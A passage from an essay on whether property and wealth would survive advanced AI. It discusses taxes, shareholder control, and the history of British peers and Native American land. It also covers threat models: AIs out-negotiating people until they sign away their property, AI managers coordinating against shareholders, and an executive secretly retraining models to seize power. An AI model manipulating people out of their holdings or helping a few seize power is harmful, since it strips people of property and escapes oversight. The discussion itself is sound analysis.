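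This evidence supports Millidge's conclusion better than his explanation. The peers did lose their dominance, but war and taxes seem to have hurt their fortunes more than new forms of capital did, and the peers could no longer vote the taxes down. Industry contributed to that loss of political power by creating the middle and working classes who demanded the vote. But most of the money did not reach the poor. Cummins (2021) found in *Where Is the Middle Class* that wealth moved from the top 1% to the rest of the top 20–30%, and that most people still died with nothing.

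Some of Millidge's readers object that many aristocratic heirs are still rich, and they are right about Britain. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, the average peer's estate fell from over £20 million early in the twentieth century to about £5 million after the Second World War, in today's money, and then recovered to nearly £15 million after 2008. On average, peers stayed in the richest 1% throughout. But Russian nobles lost nearly everything after 1917. The British figures also leave out most of each family, because titles usually passed to one son.

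The British heirs lost power but kept a comfortable living. A duke in 1850 could often choose the local member of Parliament and help to vote down a tax. His great-great-grandson has much less political influence, although he has better medicine. Millidge thinks people could likewise live far better than today while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero, like the owners in the table who end up 58 times richer but with only 5.6% of the wealth.

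That is less comforting if the price of land or energy rises as fast as total wealth, because owners whose share has fallen to 5.6% can then afford only about an eighteenth as much of it as before. The peers also had neighbours who needed the same courts and police to protect their own, smaller fortunes, and people living among much richer AIs might not have such neighbours.

### New kinds of owner

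A legislature can also change who can own property and what they can own, as the abolition of slavery shows. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid the slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. The United States abolished slavery by constitutional amendment in 1865 and did not compensate the slaveholders. Hardly anyone now thinks they had a right to own people, though many of them called abolition without compensation theft.

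If governments let AI systems own property, as Assadi proposes in *The case for AI property rights*, investors in AI companies would also lose, because the companies would have to persuade their AIs to hand over part of their wages to cover the cost of training and running them. Other owners would lose more slowly. Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that AIs would earn the best returns, so AIs that could own capital would end up with all of it, even if they respected every human's property rights. He also thinks that AIs that couldn't own anything would find it very hard to trade, so governments may feel pressure to let them own property.

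Companies can rewrite their own rules as well. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment and promised any further profit to a nonprofit. In October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it removed the caps and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares. If OpenAI's profits become enormous, the nonprofit will get roughly a quarter of them instead of nearly everything above the caps.

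### Shares without control

Shareholders own a company but usually don't run it, as Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means pointed out in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). At Meta in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had about 13% of the shares but 61% of the votes, so the other shareholders together could not outvote him. Directors also decide whether to pay a dividend, and American courts rarely overrule them. A company could reinvest its profits for decades, leaving its shareholders with a claim on a growing fortune but no income from it. They could sell their shares, but only to buyers who expected to be paid someday.

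Millidge thinks AI would widen this gap. Managers already know much more about a company than its investors do, and someone who owns a small slice of a thousand companies has little reason to study any one of them. AI managers would also think faster than the shareholders and might coordinate with one another. Shareholders could vote to dismiss an AI manager, but they would probably need another AI to tell them whether the replacement was any better.

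Control of the AI could matter more than any number of shares. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander helped write, a committee of executives and officials controls superintelligent AI. Investors become extremely rich, but even the richest have less power than the few people on the committee. The computer scientist David Duvenaud makes a similar point in an interview with Robert Wiblin, using the example of kings, who once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Every Act of Parliament still needs the British monarch's consent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

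### Signing it away

Lermen points out in *On owning galaxies* that even an AI that respected property rights could find a legally binding way to get people to sign theirs away. The loss could be spread over many deals, each of which might look good to the owner. If each of a hundred deals left him 1% poorer, he would keep only about 37% of what he started with.

Something similar happened to Native American landowners. In 1887 Congress began to divide tribal land into individual holdings, which the new owners could not sell for 25 years. From 1906 officials could lift that restriction early for anyone they judged competent. The owner then had full title but also had to pay property tax. Many sold at once for much less than the land was worth, and others lost it when they could not pay the tax. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Most of the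 loss was land that the government had declared surplus, but individual owners lost about 27 million acres. Some buyers committed fraud, but others bought the land legally from owners who were short of money.

Courts can cancel a contract if one side lacked mental capacity or had undue influence over the other. But if AIs were much better negotiators than any human, a court that applied those rules strictly might have to cancel nearly every contract between an AI and a human. People could hire AI advisers, but they would have to trust work they couldn't check. The safest protection may be to forbid people from selling some minimum holding of property, though Congress began with a rule like that and then made exceptions to it.

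### The case for continuity

In his reply to Lermen, Alexander bases his defence of present-day property on how companies train AI now. If models reliably follow a published specification, anyone who wants to use them to seize power must first change it. Alexander thinks this would be very hard to do secretly. A chief executive such as OpenAI's Sam Altman would have to replace the employees who train the models' behaviour with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, because a mistake might destroy the world he hoped to rule. Retraining every important model would probably take months, and he would have to keep anyone from alerting the government in that time. He would also need a large enough lead to overcome all other companies and countries combined. Alexander notes that two or three of OpenAI's past safety teams criticised Altman, left and founded competitors. He compares the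 plot to a hospital director trying to get the staff to poison the 1% of patients he dislikes.

Alexander also expects superintelligence to arrive soon after AI that can do ordinary office work, so companies would have little time to write a different kind of specification for it.

The main difficulty is that a model can obey the law without protecting anyone's property. Lermen points out that under OpenAI's specification, models should not act as enforcers of law or morality. A model that followed it perfectly would not steal a house, but it also would not stop someone else from stealing one. The police might use AI to stop the theft, but the owner's safety would then depend on whoever commands the police.

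Another commenter read *AI 2027* as a story about a new ruling class that pushes the shareholders aside, and said that newly powerful groups often overthrow old ones when technology changes. Alexander replied that the committee might include some of OpenAI's biggest shareholders, and that such people might well keep money in use.

Money could survive, however, without everyone keeping their existing fortune. Some commenters suggested that a company board dividing up the gains might use shareholdings as a focal point, because they are already recorded. The writer Tomas Bjartur thought equal shares for everyone in the conspiracy would be more natural. Umbeck's account of the gold fields supports Bjartur's view, because the miners divided the ground among those who could fight for it.

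Also, the shortage of time protects owners only during the transition. Afterwards, the people in charge could use very capable AI to rewrite the rules and take as long as they liked. Alexander's argument is therefore strong against a secret plot by one executive but weaker against changes that a board or a government makes openly.

### Taxing AI fortunes

Alexander considers one open change, a tax, "pretty likely". In Astral Codex Ten, he suggests that voters who tolerate great fortunes today because the economy needs capitalists may feel less generous towards plutocrats who are immortal and unemployed. To shrink the fortunes' share of the economy, the tax would only have to make them grow more slowly than the economy does. If the economy grew by 15% a year, and fortunes earned 20% while their owners spent nothing, an annual wealth tax of 5% would cut the fortunes' growth to 14%. After 79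 years, their share of the economy would have halved, although each fortune would be about 30,000 times as large as at the start.

People disagree about whether such a tax would show the rule of law working or failing. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek objects to progressive taxation because it lets a majority impose on a minority a rate that the majority will never pay. On that view, a tax aimed at a few hundred AI billionaires is worded as a general rule but applies only to them, and the same majority could raise the rate next year. In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), the philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue that nobody has a prior right to their pretax income, because markets and property would not exist without a government that taxes. If they are right, a tax passed by the proper procedure helps define what an owner owns.

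Proposition 40, on California's November 2026 ballot, shows how the two views differ in practice. It proposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of the state's billionaires, mainly to pay for health care. According to Ballotpedia's *California billionaire's tax qualifies for the November ballot*, the tax would apply to anyone who had lived in the state on 1 January 2026, more than five months before the measure qualified. Someone with $2 billion would owe $100 million, payable over five years. TIME (2026) reported that opponents, including Governor Gavin Newsom, argued that billionaires would leave and that their departure would damage the economy. The Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* puts the permanent loss of income tax from departing billionaires at a net $25 billion.

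The early date fits badly with Fuller's requirement that people know the rules in advance, because a billionaire could not escape the tax by moving after the measure qualified. Supporters can reply that any later date would have given the richest people time to avoid the tax. The US Supreme Court has accepted modestly retroactive taxes, as in *United States v. Carlton* (1994). Hayek's followers would object to the tax even without the early date, but Murphy and Nagel could accept it if it followed fair procedures.

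Mowshowitz thinks the California tax would be destructive because the people who owe it would take their capital elsewhere. But he thinks the world's main powers could collect such a tax everywhere if they wanted to. He doubts that voters would still be among those powers once they had no economic or military importance.

Who commands the robots would therefore matter more than the tax rate. Suppose a law takes 90% of every fortune above a billion dollars. If the richest owners command the robots and still pay because a court orders them to, the rule of law is working, however much they lose. If the government commands the robots and taxes its rivals but exempts its friends, that is rule by law. Even an honest government that collected most of the world's AI wealth might become too strong for anyone to restrain, unless it passed the money on to people who could then keep it. In the first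 case, owners with armies would also need a strong reason to pay. Britain's peers had such a reason to accept the Parliament Act, because the king could have created enough new peers to outvote them.
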